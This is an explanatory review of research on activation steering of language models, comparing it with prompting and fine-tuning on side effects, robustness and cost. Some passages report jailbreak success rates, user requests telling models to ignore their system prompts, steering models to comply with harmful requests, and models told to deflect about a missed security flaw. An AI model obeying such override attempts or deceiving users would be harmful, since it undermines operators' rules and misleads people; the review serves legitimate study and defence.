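| Model and method | Behaviour | Coherence | Accuracy |
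|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, unsteered | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% |
| With prompting | 2.98 | 4.63 | 66.2% |
| With Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
| With both | 3.86 | 2.52 | 52.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, unsteered | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5% |
| With prompting | 3.11 | 4.95 | 86.9% |
| With Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |
| With both | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79.0% |

Auto Steer changed behaviour more than prompting did, but it made the reasoning much less coherent and lowered accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points compared with prompting. Sprejer and colleagues conclude that simple prompting gives the best overall balance.

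However, the prompts hardly changed the behaviour score, especially in the 70B model, where it rose by only 0.02. Prompts with so little effect on behaviour would also do little damage. A fairer comparison would use stronger prompts or weaker steering, so that both changed behaviour by the same amount. Sprejer and colleagues tested only the tool's default steering strength, and they acknowledge that a lower one might do less harm.

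The average also combines behaviours that affected accuracy very differently. Steering towards formal or analytical answers did less damage because answers to exam questions already have those traits. But when Auto Steer made the 8B model "educational", accuracy fell to 24.7%, about the level of guessing. The researchers counted answers without the required format as wrong, so some of the fall may come from answers that never reached a clear choice.

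The coherence score can't show how many answers were off-topic, because its lowest grade also covers random words and missing answers. Coherence and accuracy were moderately correlated (about 0.3 in both models), which is consistent with some answers failing on both, but a steered answer could also be coherent and wrong.

### Earlier papers that favoured steering

In their 2025 survey, Wehner and colleagues counted the results of published comparisons. Steering controlled the target better than prompting in 18 papers and worse in 7. It controlled the target better than fine-tuning in 18 papers, equally well in 3 and worse in 5.

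Most of the evidence in the survey is about whether steering achieved its aim. Far fewer papers checked what happened to the model's other abilities. Only seven comparisons with prompting did so, and steering preserved those abilities better in four of them. It also did better in eight of the eleven such comparisons with fine-tuning.

Wehner and colleagues warn that most of the comparisons come from papers about steering, which biases the count towards steering. Researchers who propose a new method usually spend more effort tuning it than improving the baseline, and may be less likely to publish if a prompt does better. Each paper also counts once, so AxBench, which tests hundreds of concepts, counts as much as a paper that tests a single behaviour.

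The comparison with fine-tuning also depends on how methods are classified. The survey counts learned interventions such as LoReFT as representation engineering, so some strong results are credited to steering instead of fine-tuning. Steering always did better than fine-tuning in comparisons with fewer than 500 training examples. The survey presents this only as a weak indication, but it agrees with SteerScope's results for A-PSR on small training sets.

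### Baselines, tasks and metrics

The quality of the prompt explains part of the disagreement. *Want Better Synthetic Data?* (2026) steered models that were writing training data in languages with little available text, then measured how well other models learned from the data. When the prompt was only an instruction, steering often produced large gains, sometimes more than ten points on F1, a measure of classification accuracy. The gains were smaller when the prompt included examples, probably because the examples supplied some of the same guidance as steering.

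The way a comparison sets steering strength can also bias it in favor of steering. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) replies to AxBench and argues that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. It chose the best of 20 strengths separately for each feature and its label, but used an average score for prompting because prompts have no strength to choose. Searching for the best strength is fair because adjustable strength is steering's main advantage, but the result needs testing on new requests. Otherwise, luck in the search raises the steering score but not the prompting score.

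The choice of task can reverse the ranking even when one team runs all the methods. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tested a new steering method on three models. Prompting was the best method on AxBench, whose targets are mostly topics. In all three models, the new method did better than prompting on TruthfulQA and on tests of personality and emotion. Some earlier results fit this pattern. Bas and Novak found that steering matched prompting for personality traits but fell far behind for public figures, and Macocco and colleagues found steering better at reducing toxicity but worse at adding everyday nouns.

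One likely reason is that a prompt can easily tell a model to mention a topic such as golf, but a model told to be truthful may still repeat a misconception that it treats as true. None of these studies tested that explanation directly.

Some of the remaining disagreement arises because studies measure different things, so their rankings can differ and still all be correct. A study that measures only the target will favour a method that expresses it strongly, even if the rest of the answer suffers. AxBench's overall score can still rank A-PSR above prompting, while SteerScope's broader composite shows larger side effects for A-PSR than for prompting.

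Researchers can also combine the approaches. Heyman and Vandeputte found that prompting plus steering followed instructions more accurately than prompting alone, but made some models' answers less coherent. Wehner and colleagues found four papers that tested steering together with another method, and in all four the combination controlled the target better than either method alone. Sprejer and colleagues reported that adding a prompt to Auto Steer strengthened the behaviour in the 8B model but weakened it in the 70B model.

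### Small models and artificial concepts

AxBench and SteerScope both use Gemma 2 models from 2024, with at most 9 billion weights. Results for much larger and newer models could differ in either direction. Larger models usually follow instructions better, which should help prompting. In AxBench, prompting improved more than any other method from the smaller Gemma model to the larger one. But in SteerScope, A-PSR's loss of relevance also fell by more than half on the larger model.

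The concepts are artificial too. A language model wrote their labels, and Wu and colleagues note that these often describe particular words or phrases instead of broader ideas. The benchmarks then pair each concept with unrelated requests, so a model may have to bring rental equipment into an explanation of natural selection. This is a demanding test of whether an answer still addresses the question. Making a chatbot sound more formal is easier, since almost any question can have a formal answer, so its answers might stray less.

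Finally, a language model assigns the scores. In AxBench, the judging model also wrote the prompts and the positive training examples, so it may have favoured its own style. Yang and colleagues kept the same judge but had a different model write the prompts and examples. To check the judge, Wu and colleagues had five people score 30 steered answers each. The judge's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.58, about the same as the 0.57 between pairs of people. The judge was therefore about as reliable as a single human rater, but people agreed only moderately with each other. Averaging over hundreds of concepts removes much of that noise, but not a preference that the judge applies to every answer.

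## How can the side effects be reduced?

Weaker steering reduces most side effects, but it also weakens the target concept. Newer methods try to improve that trade-off by steering only some tokens or parts of the model, or by choosing a less disruptive shift. Developers can also train the model to tolerate steering. Several of these methods do less damage than adding a fixed vector, but in some comparisons they also had less effect on the target, which may partly explain why they did less damage.

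### Weaker steering

Reducing the strength of a poor vector until the text reads well can leave little of the intended effect. Heyman and Vandeputte steered three models towards evil, sycophancy and hallucination, adjusting the strength until the answers reached a chosen coherence score. With difference of means in Llama-3.1-8B, the average trait score was 49.8 out of 100 at a coherence of 80, but only 30.2 when the steered answers had to be as coherent as prompted ones. Prompting alone averaged 95.7. Adding a matching instruction to the prompt can recover some of the lost effect, as it did in Braun and colleagues' summaries.

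A strength that passes one quality check may fail another. Herbster and colleagues looked for the strongest effect that kept coherence at 90% or more of the well-behaved unsteered model's score. Adding a fixed honesty vector to Llama-3.3-70B met this threshold but lowered the model's MMLU score by about 13 percentage points. By contrast, *Steering at the Source* reports that for five of the six traits it covers, MMLU accuracy barely changed even at strengths that made the text incoherent.

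### Steering only the tokens that need it

Herbster and colleagues developed two methods that check each token before changing it. They tested both methods in their honesty and compassion experiments, where steering had to counteract a bad system prompt. In one scenario, the model had missed a security flaw in a code review and had instructions to deflect when the affected user asked about it. In others, it had instructions to be cold towards someone in distress.

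They first trained a linear probe to separate the model's good answers from its bad ones. The probe's weights, scaled to a norm of 1, give the direction *u*, and the boundary between the two groups gives a threshold *m*. For each token, the method calculates ρ = *h* · *u*, the amount of the trait already present. If ρ is at or above *m*, the token stays as it is. Otherwise, the *target method* moves it to a fixed level *s*:

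$$h' = h + (s - \rho)\,u$$

This is clamping, but only for tokens below the threshold. The *reflection method* moves the token across the threshold by an amount that depends on how far below it started:

$$h' = h + 2\alpha\,(m - \rho)\,u$$

At α = 1, the token ends up as far above the threshold as it was below.

Suppose *m* = 1 and *s* = 2. For a token at ρ = 0.2, the target method adds 1.8 and full reflection adds 1.6. Neither method moves a token at ρ = 1.3, but a fixed addition of 1.8 would move it to 3.1.

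| Starting value of ρ | After fixed addition of 1.8 | After target method | After reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 1.3 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The two methods differ most just below the threshold. The target method still moves the token at 0.9 a long way, while reflection hardly moves it.

The experiments used much higher strengths than this example. Reflection used an α of 3 or 4, and at 4 it would add 6.4 to the token at 0.2. The target level was 24 or 36 standard deviations above the average good answer, although these standard deviations were calculated from whole-answer averages, which vary less than single tokens do. Both methods make large changes to the tokens they act on, so any protection comes from leaving the other tokens unchanged.

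The table shows the trait score followed by the coherence score, both out of 100, at the settings that Herbster and colleagues selected.

| Method | Llama, honesty | Llama, compassion | Qwen, honesty | Qwen, compassion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered, good system prompt | 93 / 95 | 81 / 94 | 94 / 95 | 83 / 95 |
| Unsteered, bad system prompt | 24 / 94 | 25 / 88 | 31 / 94 | 20 / 91 |
| Fixed addition | 75 / 89 | 78 / 87 | 80 / 93 | 71 / 95 |
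| Target method | 77 / 87 | 75 / 91 | 66 / 92 | 77 / 95 |
| Reflection | 62 / 89 | 71 / 95 | 54 / 93 | 78 / 95 |

All three methods recovered much of the lost behaviour, but checking each token did not make the models more honest. Fixed addition did about as well as the target method in Llama and clearly better than both new methods in Qwen. Coherence differed noticeably only for compassion in Llama, where reflection scored 95 and fixed addition 87.

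The methods differed more on MMLU. These are Llama's accuracies:

| Method | Steered towards honesty | Steered towards compassion |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 82.2% | 82.2% |
| Fixed addition | about 69% | about 75% |
| Target method | 65.8% | 78.3% |
| Reflection | 78.9% | 82.1% |

The target method did even more damage than fixed addition when steering towards honesty. Herbster and colleagues found that Llama's activations on neutral text, such as exam questions, lie near or below the honesty threshold, so the method pushes many tokens that need no correction. In Qwen, which doesn't have this problem, the target method lost less than one point. It therefore helps to check where ordinary text falls relative to such a threshold before using it.

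Reflection preserved accuracy best in Llama, but it also changed behaviour least, so its advantage may partly come from weaker steering. The results for compassion in Qwen are more convincing, because reflection had a larger effect than fixed addition and stayed within about 2.5 points of the unsteered model on MMLU, while fixed addition lowered accuracy.

In a later test on toxicity, a judge compared steered and unsteered answers to general requests, with a correction for length. A win rate of 0.5 means no loss of quality. In Llama, fixed addition had a win rate of 0.37 at a strength of 1 and 0.06 at a strength of 3, while the two new methods stayed between 0.44 and 0.53 at every strength. But the researchers measured toxicity at layer 26 and win rates at layer 29, so these results don't show the trade-off between toxicity and quality at any single setting.

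### Longer conversations

Some side effects build up over a conversation. Herbster and colleagues had a second, unsteered copy of the model play the user for five turns in the honesty scenarios and ten in the compassion scenarios. All three methods maintained the desired trait throughout, but fixed addition made the model repeat itself more.

In Llama's compassion conversations with fixed addition, the share of four-word sequences repeated within an answer rose from about 4% to 18% by the ninth turn, and coherence declined. The rise was smaller with the target method, and repetition stayed stable with reflection. In the honesty conversations, repetition within an answer stayed below 5% for every method. Answers with fixed addition still reused the most text from earlier turns, while answers with reflection reused about as much as those from the unsteered model with an honest prompt. This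 difference would not show up in a test with one question and one answer.

The honesty vector also worked in *Among Us*, a game in which two impostors win by deceiving their crewmates. When the researchers steered the Llama impostors towards honesty, the crew's win rate rose from 49% to 95% with the target method and to 80% with reflection. Herbster and colleagues attribute the change to honesty, arguing that these methods don't measurably reduce ability. But with the same vector, the target method lowered the same model's MMLU score by 16 points, so part of the rise to 95% may have come from the impostors playing worse.

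### Should the prompt be steered too?

The results above come from steering the prompt as well as the answer. When Herbster and colleagues steered only the generated tokens, Llama's honesty score fell from 75 to 38 with fixed addition and from 77 to 42 with the target method, while coherence improved by only two points. They suggest that steering the prompt weakens the bad instruction before the model starts writing.

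Whether to steer the question as well as the answer may matter less when the prompt doesn't oppose the steering. Heyman and Vandeputte found no substantial difference between steering both and steering only the answer. Their test questions included no instruction to behave in the opposite way.

### Learning where a prompt would push

Heyman and Vandeputte learn how strongly to steer each token by imitating the effect of a prompt. The model writes an answer under an instruction to be sycophantic, for example, then processes that answer with and without the instruction. The difference in activations at each token measures the instruction's effect there. Sycophancy prompts had the largest effect at sentence boundaries and at points where the answer could turn towards or away from flattery.

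Their *prompt steering replacement* (PSR) imitates this pattern with

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(h \cdot w + b)\,z$$

where *z* is the steering vector, and *w* and *b* are learned numbers that set how strongly to push each token. If *h* · *w* + *b* is −0.5, the token doesn't move. If it is 2, the method adds 2α*z*. Training makes the steered activations as close as possible to the prompted ones. For the personality traits, the researchers discarded incoherent answers and those that lacked the trait, so the method learned only from prompts that had worked.

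The table shows average scores for the three traits at a coherence of 80. All the learned methods in it were trained to match the prompted activations.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, one layer | 46.1 | 49.8 | 74.8 |
| Learned, even push, one layer | 79.3 | 89.0 | 71.6 |
| Learned, varying push, one layer (S-PSR) | 91.1 | 98.8 | 83.3 |
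| Learned, even push, every layer | 98.9 | 98.9 | 96.1 |
| Learned, varying push, every layer (A-PSR) | 98.6 | 99.2 | 96.8 |

Comparing the two learned one-layer methods comes close to isolating the effect of pushing every token equally. Both steer the same layer and produce equally coherent text, although each learned its own vector. Varying the push across tokens raised the trait score by 10 to 12 points, which supports the idea that an equal push causes some of the harm.

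That advantage nearly disappears when the methods steer every layer. Judging by the activations, this may be because later layers partly shift the push's effect towards the tokens where a prompt would have acted, even if the push starts out equal across tokens. Steering every layer may therefore help more than varying the strength, at least for these traits.

Varying the steering strength seems to help answers stay on the question. On AxBench, A-PSR scored 1.43 out of 2 for relevance in Gemma-2-2B, compared with 1.28 for steering with equal strength at every layer. In Gemma-2-9B, the scores were 1.74 and 1.55. Both methods expressed the target concept to a similar degree, so weaker steering doesn't explain the gap. Prompting still produced more relevant answers, scoring 1.76 in the 2B model and 1.86 in the 9B model.

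PSR works less well on formatting instructions. Gemma-2-9B followed 85.7% of them when they were in the prompt, but only 71.9% with the best PSR method. One reason is that a single vector for "use several sections" can't specify how many sections to use. On instructions that don't need such a detail, the best PSR method beat prompting in three of the four models, but not in Gemma-2-9B.

### Steering a few attention heads

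A vector computed from the residual stream may include information unrelated to the trait. *Steering at the Source* tests whether steering only the attention heads that produce the trait does less damage. Earlier, Li and colleagues also steered selected heads, but chose them with probes.

The newer method computes a difference of means for each attention head, then measures how much that difference contributes to the difference in the whole layer's attention output. Three heads in layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B and three in layer 14 of Llama-3.1-8B ranked highest for every trait tested: evil, sycophancy, hallucination, humour, passion and helplessness. When the researchers switched off the highest-ranked heads in several of Qwen's layers, prompts for these traits had much less effect, while coherence and MMLU accuracy stayed stable. Switching off random heads did not weaken the traits.

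They then compared five places to steer by the average trait score each could reach while coherence stayed at 80 or above. They tested adding and suppressing each trait, which gave 12 comparisons per model. Steering only the three heads was best in 11 of the 12 for Qwen and 9 of the 12 for Llama. In Llama, it came second to steering the residual stream just after the attention step when adding evil, sycophancy or hallucination.

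For all six traits in both models, adding the trait broke coherence at lower strengths and more abruptly than suppressing it did. The researchers think this is because adding an extreme trait moves the model towards text it rarely writes, while suppressing the trait moves it back towards ordinary answers. A strength that is safe for suppressing a trait may therefore be too high for adding it, so experimenters should test the two directions separately.

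It is unclear how well this approach works in larger models. Such heads also appeared in tests on Gemma-3-12B and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, but they were spread over several layers. It is also unclear whether the answers stay relevant, because the judge rated only the trait and coherence.

### Steering single dimensions

Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, go further and steer individual numbers within an activation. Their method compares matched pairs of good and bad examples and counts how often each number is higher in the good example. It selects at most 100 of the numbers that differ most consistently and multiplies each by a factor, so a number already close to zero barely changes.

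In one experiment, researchers steered a single attention head, whose output contains 128 numbers, while Llama-2-7B-chat answered yes-or-no questions. Accuracy was 70.5% without steering, 73.7% with the better of two methods that steered the whole head, and 74.5% when they changed only one of the 128 numbers. Changing some of the other numbers lowered accuracy, so a steering vector can contain parts that work against its purpose.

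The 74.5% is the best result from a sweep of every fourth number, so some of it may be due to luck. Yes-or-no questions also can't show whether longer answers would stay fluent or relevant.

### Finding a less disruptive shift

Several different activations can contain the same amount of the target concept. *Collateral-damage minimising activation steering* (COAST), which *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* introduces, looks for the one that disturbs the rest of the activation least. It scales the original activation *h* to a norm of 1 and solves

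$$\min_x\;(x-h)^{\top}\Sigma\,(x-h) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x\| = 1,\;\; x \cdot u = c$$

where *u* is the concept direction and *c* is the alignment the user wants. The matrix Σ comes from activations on other text, such as a general collection of documents. It makes changes costly along directions that the model uses often and strongly. The method then restores the activation's original norm.

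For example, suppose that an activation is (0, 0.8, 0.6), that the first coordinate is the concept, and that the user wants *c* = 0.6. An ordinary rotation shrinks the other two coordinates in proportion and gives (0.6, 0.64, 0.48). If a change in the second coordinate carries nine times the penalty of the same change in the third, the best solution is about (0.6, 0.73, 0.33). It contains as much of the concept as the ordinary rotation does, but the total penalty for changing the other two coordinates is half as large. If the penalty is the same in all directions, COAST gives the ordinary rotation.

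The researchers steered four models to comply with harmful requests, then measured how often this succeeded and how accurate the models were on six benchmarks of 100 questions each. At the same success rate, models steered with COAST were up to 20% more accurate than models steered by adding a vector. COAST also raised the success rate by up to 30% compared with Vu and Nguyen's rotation within a fixed plane.

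The comparison with ordinary rotation shows how little of this comes from Σ. The table gives averages over many steering strengths.

| Model | Success, rotation | Success, COAST | Accuracy, rotation | Accuracy, COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.7% | 52.1% | 66.0% | 65.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.7% | 54.8% | 60.1% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.6% | 6.9% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.3% | 19.5% | 71.9% | 72.2% |

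Most of COAST's advantage over addition therefore seems to come from rotating the activation. COAST scored higher than ordinary rotation on school maths problems in all four models, but only by 0.3 to 2.3 points. It slowed text generation by 0.9 to 4.0% compared with no steering.

Aparin and Gaintseva compared rotation and addition at the same angle and found that strong rotation did more damage. The COAST experiments compared them at the same success rate, so the two findings can both be true even though they seem to conflict.

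### Training the model to tolerate steering

An earlier approach changes the model instead of the vector. *Steering Without Side Effects* (Stickland et al., 2024) describes *KL-then-steer*, which first trains the model with the steering vector switched on, so that its next-token probabilities on harmless requests stay close to those of the original, unsteered model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which gives the method its name, measures how much two probability distributions differ. Stickland and colleagues then used the vector to make the trained model more resistant to harmful requests.

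This method suits safety steering, because answers to harmless requests should stay the same. It is less suited to a style such as formality, because the user wants those answers to change too. It also requires training the model's weights.

### Choosing a strength

Whichever method an experimenter uses, the published procedures suggest the following steps:

1. **Set limits in advance.** Measure relevance, fluency and coherence without steering, and decide how much loss is acceptable. The 90% rule is a reasonable start. If the unsteered model scores 95 for coherence, the steered model must score at least 85.5.
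2. **Try a few middle layers.** The best layers in Herbster and colleagues' tests were about a third of the way through Llama and halfway through Qwen. They note that a small set of prompts is enough for this step, because the differences between layers are large.
3. **Search by halving.** Heyman and Vandeputte start with a range from 0 to 10 and test the midpoint. If coherence is above the limit, they search the upper half, and otherwise the lower half. Ten rounds narrow the range to about 0.01. This assumes that coherence falls steadily as strength rises, so it is worth testing a few other strengths as well.
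4. **Use no more than necessary.** The search finds the highest strength within the limit. If a lower one expresses the concept well enough, use that.
5. **Test the chosen strength on new prompts.** Include full-length answers, conversations with several turns and a benchmark of unrelated abilities. Repeat the search to steer in the opposite direction.

Running the same search with plain addition is also worthwhile, to check that a more complicated method helps. The gains reported here for the threshold methods, head steering, single-dimension steering, COAST and KL-then-steer all come from the researchers who proposed those methods. A-PSR has also done well in the separate benchmark by Yang and colleagues.

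## When is steering worth using?

In the large benchmarks, a well-written prompt added a concept to answers with fewer side effects than steering, so a prompt is usually the better first choice. The case for steering is stronger when training examples are scarce, when someone wants to adjust an effect by degrees or suppress it, when users may try to override a prompt, and in research on what a model represents. The evidence is mixed in all these cases and often depends on the steering method.

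### Few training examples

In earlier comparisons, steering outperformed fine-tuning on small training sets. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, tested whether this holds for stopping a model from helping with harmful requests. They used the same 5,406 prompts, each with a safe and an unsafe response, for DPO and three steering methods. The models were Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 14 billion weights.

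Contrastive activation addition and probe-based steering each add a fixed vector. *Flow-based steering* instead trains a small network *g* to move activations from where unsafe responses lie to where safe ones lie. It changes each activation in three steps:

$$h_{k+1} = h_k + \frac{T}{3}\,g(h_k, t_k)$$

*T* is the steering strength, which was 0.7 in the main tests, and *t* is the progress along the path. Because *g* depends on the activation, steering can move different tokens' activations in different directions.

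The table shows averages over the three models. The attack columns show the success rates of two kinds of jailbreak (prompts written to get past a model's safety training).

| Method | Attack A | Attack B | Harmless requests refused | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 41.1% | 28.8% | 20.5% | 65.9% |
| DPO | 2.7% | 1.7% | 27.7% | 65.3% |
| Contrastive activation addition | 40.7% | 29.1% | 21.7% | 66.3% |
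| Probe-based steering | 40.9% | 28.9% | 20.3% | 65.7% |
| Flow-based steering | 30.8% | 19.8% | 28.1% | 61.6% |

DPO gave by far the strongest protection. Flow-based steering stopped only a quarter to a third of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, yet it caused as many unnecessary refusals as DPO and lowered the MMLU score by 4.3 points. The two fixed vectors had almost no effect.

Weak steering may be part of the reason. Guan and colleagues scaled both fixed vectors to a norm of 1 and added them at a strength of 1. Based on the activation norms that Bhandari and Wade measured, this would be about a tenth the size of a typical Llama activation and, if these Qwen models resemble the one they tested, a tiny fraction of a Qwen one. But stronger steering didn't reliably help. When Guan and colleagues raised the strength of contrastive activation addition to 4 at a layer halfway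 through Llama, the model complied more often with both harmful and harmless requests. Successful attacks rose from 38.8% to 61.8%, and refusals of harmless requests fell from 11.5% to 2.0%.

Another test on the smallest Qwen model measured how much data each method needs, using training sets from 100 pairs up to the full collection. DPO kept improving with more data, while the fixed vectors gained little. Flow-based steering matched or beat DPO on some of the small sets, provided that every prompt had one clearly safe and one clearly unsafe response. This is the best evidence here for steering with few examples, but it comes from one small model and one kind of attack, and the results for more than 200 pairs are from single runs.

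The study had no prompting baseline, but prompting needs no training examples and still beat A-PSR in SteerScope's small-data test. A shortage of examples is therefore a reason to choose steering over fine-tuning, but not over prompting.

### When the model changes later

Developers often fine-tune a model again after its safety training. Guan and colleagues did this with 20,000 harmless examples, then reapplied the old steering without recomputing it. The success rate of attack A rose from 2.7% to 43.6% with DPO and from 30.8% to 60.2% with flow-based steering. DPO lost more protection but was still safer than steering.

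How well flow-based steering held up after the model update depended on the layer. With steering at layer 8 of Llama, attack A succeeded only 7.7% of the time before the update and 71.2% after it. At layer 16, the attack's success rate fell from 15.3% to 9.9%. An operator who chose the layer by its initial results would have picked layer 8, where steering later failed, so steering should be retested after each model update.

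Reading activations worked better here than changing them. Guan and colleagues ran finished answers through a separate 32B Qwen model, used a linear probe on its activations to flag harmful ones, and replaced those with refusals. For the fine-tuned 14B model with DPO, this cut the average success rate of the two attacks from 50.0% to 4.2%, while refusals of harmless requests rose only from 10.8% to 12.4%. Answers that the probe doesn't flag are left unchanged, so the method can't make them repetitive or off-target. A text classifier can trigger the same refusals. The probe needs far less compute if it can reuse activations from the model that wrote the answer, but in this experiment the second model had to process each answer.

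### Adjusting the effect by degrees

Unlike a prompt, a steering vector has a numerical strength. This makes steering attractive for uses such as a formality slider or an experiment that needs small, regular changes. But equal steps in strength don't always change behaviour by the same amount, or even in the same direction.

Guan and colleagues tested flow-based steering at different strengths, and their results include all three possibilities. The figures below are attack success rates at one layer of each model, so lower is better.

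| Strength *T* | Qwen2.5-1.5B, layer 12 | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 8 | Qwen2.5-14B, layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 48.4% | 39.6% | 32.0% |
| 0.5 | 42.8% | 30.6% | 37.2% |
| 0.7 | 38.8% | 26.6% | 37.6% |
| 1 | 32.0% | 26.0% | 41.2% |
| 1.5 | 26.2% | 47.4% | 48.0% |

In the smallest model, the control adjusts safety gradually. In Llama, it improves safety until *T* = 1, then makes the model less safe than it was without steering. In the largest model, every increase reduces safety, although steering at layer 31 did reduce successful attacks there. Anyone who offers users a slider would need to test its whole range.

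Like steering, fine-tuning can be adjusted in strength. An operator with enough examples to train a LoRA correction can multiply that correction by a number before adding it to the weights. Wu, Yu and colleagues trained LoRA at several such strengths in their work on RePS.

### Suppressing a concept

Steering beat prompting in Macocco and colleagues' toxicity tests, but an operator might want to remove other things too. Wu, Yu and colleagues tested suppression on hundreds of concepts in four Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion weights. They rewrote ordinary requests to encourage a concept, then tried to keep it out of the answers. One defence was a system prompt that GPT-4o-mini wrote for each concept, instructing the model to avoid it. The other was a vector trained with RePS, the preference method that also covers removing the concept, and applied at a negative strength. The score was the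 AxBench harmonic mean with concept expression reversed, so an answer with no trace of the concept got 2 for that part.

The system prompt scored higher than the steering vector in all six comparisons, with scores of 1.26 to 1.45 against 0.83 to 1.21. The gap was smaller in the two larger models, mainly because the prompt did worse there. These results favour using a system prompt when a user only wants a model to avoid a subject.

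### Rules that users try to override

A system prompt and a user's message both reach the model as text, so a user can ask the model to disregard the system prompt. But the user can't directly remove a vector that the operator adds to the model's activations.

To test this, Wu, Yu and colleagues took 20 rules that a program can check, like those in IFEval, and wrote requests telling the model to ignore its system prompt. The scores again run from 0 to 2.

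| Model | System prompt before the request | RePS vector |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.561 | 0.952 at layer 20, 0.518 at layer 31 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.427 | 0.870 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.275 | 0.734 |

Wu, Yu and colleagues suggest that models which follow instructions better are also easier to persuade to ignore their system prompts. In the two larger models, the steering vector resisted such attempts much better than the system prompt did. In the 9B model it did so only at the earlier layer, so the advantage can depend on which layer is steered.

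Moving the system prompt after the user's message lowered its score in this test. Another test on the 12B model filled the prompt with examples of the rule being broken. In that test, a system prompt at the end did about as well as the vector, and both did much better than a system prompt at the start. However, a model is prone to reveal a system prompt placed at the end.

This is one of the better arguments for steering, since some users do want to get around operators' rules. But it only applies when the steering effect is strong enough to be worth protecting. A vector that barely changes the answers will seem robust because an attacker has little to remove.

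### Memory and computation

In the blog post *On representation steering*, Wu (2025), the lead researcher of AxBench, compares the resources needed to run steering, prompting and LoRA, and argues that the savings from steering are usually too small to determine which method to use, although papers often describe steering as efficient.

A prompt takes up memory because the model stores numbers for each token, called keys and values, which later tokens consult through attention. With *L* layers and *d*ₖ + *d*ᵥ stored numbers per token in each layer, a prompt of *x* tokens adds

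$$M_{\text{prompt}} = x\,(d_k + d_v)\,L$$

At one layer, a steering vector adds only *H* numbers, where *H* is the length of an activation, while a LoRA correction of rank *r* adds 2*rH*.

Wu's example model has about 7 billion weights, 32 layers, activations of 4,096 numbers and 128 stored numbers per token in each layer. If a 4,096-token conversation includes a 400-token system prompt, the prompt takes up 400/4,096, or 9.8%, of the memory for keys and values. The table compares this with the other methods, using the same formulas.

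| Method | Extra numbers stored | Relative to a 4,096-token conversation | Relative to a 16,384-token conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400-token system prompt | 1,638,400 | 9.8% | 2.4% |
| Rank-8 LoRA, one layer | 65,536 | 0.39% | 0.10% |
| Steering vector, one layer | 4,096 | 0.02% | 0.006% |

The vector is 400 times smaller than the prompt, but the prompt is already a modest share of the total, and that share shrinks as conversations get longer. The AxBench prompts that averaged 93 tokens are shorter and would take up 2.3% of the shorter conversation. An operator who needs only one LoRA correction can merge it into the weights, where it takes no extra memory.

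The differences in computation are smaller still. By Wu's formulas, the 400-token prompt adds about 0.1% to the computation for each new token in the shorter conversation, compared with 0.003% for LoRA and 0.0002% for the vector. These figures exclude the one-time processing of the prompt, as well as the work of collecting examples, computing a vector, choosing its layer and strength, and building software that can apply it. For a single behaviour, setting up the vector could easily take more work than it saves.

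### Building the control in from the start

All the methods so far add control to a finished model. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-weight model, Mancelle-3B, to accept steering. They did this from the beginning of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training.

They explain the problem with a simplified model trained on text from two sources, Wikipedia and Reddit. Such a model has to guess the source from the text so far, so the probability that the next token is *w* is a weighted average:

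$$P(w) = P(\text{Wikipedia})\,P(w \mid \text{Wikipedia}) + P(\text{Reddit})\,P(w \mid \text{Reddit})$$

Suppose a slang word has a probability of 0.02 in Wikipedia text and 0.10 in Reddit text. If the model is 90% sure it is continuing a Wikipedia article rather than a Reddit post, the word's probability is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.028. A few casual sentences in the context might lower that confidence to 20%, which would triple the word's probability to 0.084. Whoever writes the context therefore controls the model's guess about the source, unless the operator supplies the source separately. If the operator fixes it at Wikipedia, the casual sentences can no longer change the guess, although they still affect the text in other ways.

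Mancelle-3B has such a separate input, with 844 concepts in place of two sources. Castillo and colleagues derived the concepts from sparse-autoencoder features of a Gemma model and labelled each stretch of training text with some of the concepts it contained and some it didn't. A separate encoder processes these labels, and the part of the network that writes text can read the encoder's output but can't change it. Castillo and colleagues also spliced documents together, so that the labels were often a better guide to the next passage than the text before it. In normal use the model predicts its own labels for each new passage, and an operator steers it by blending in the labels for a target concept.

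Mancelle-3B expressed AxBench concepts more strongly than Pythia-2.8B, an older open model of similar size, whether Pythia was steered with prompting, LoRA, a linear probe or difference of means. Difference of means came close only at strengths that ruined the text. Mancelle-3B was about as steerable as two stronger models, Qwen2.5-3B and SmolLM3-3B, were with prompting, but its answers were worse overall.

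The clearest difference was in resistance to users. Castillo and colleagues had another language model write additions to each request that were meant to make the steered concept disappear. Mancelle-3B kept 92% of its concept score, while prompted Qwen and SmolLM3 kept 26% and 19%. Much of this advantage may come from training on steered examples, because Pythia, trained on similar examples to follow a concept named in its prompt, kept 85%. The gap between Pythia and Mancelle-3B was wider against a more persistent attacker trained by trial and error, which defeated 21 of the 47 concepts that Pythia had expressed but only 2 of 37 for Mancelle-3B. The built-in control protects only against users who write text, since someone who runs the model and can add vectors to the residual stream can still weaken it about as much as ordinary steering.

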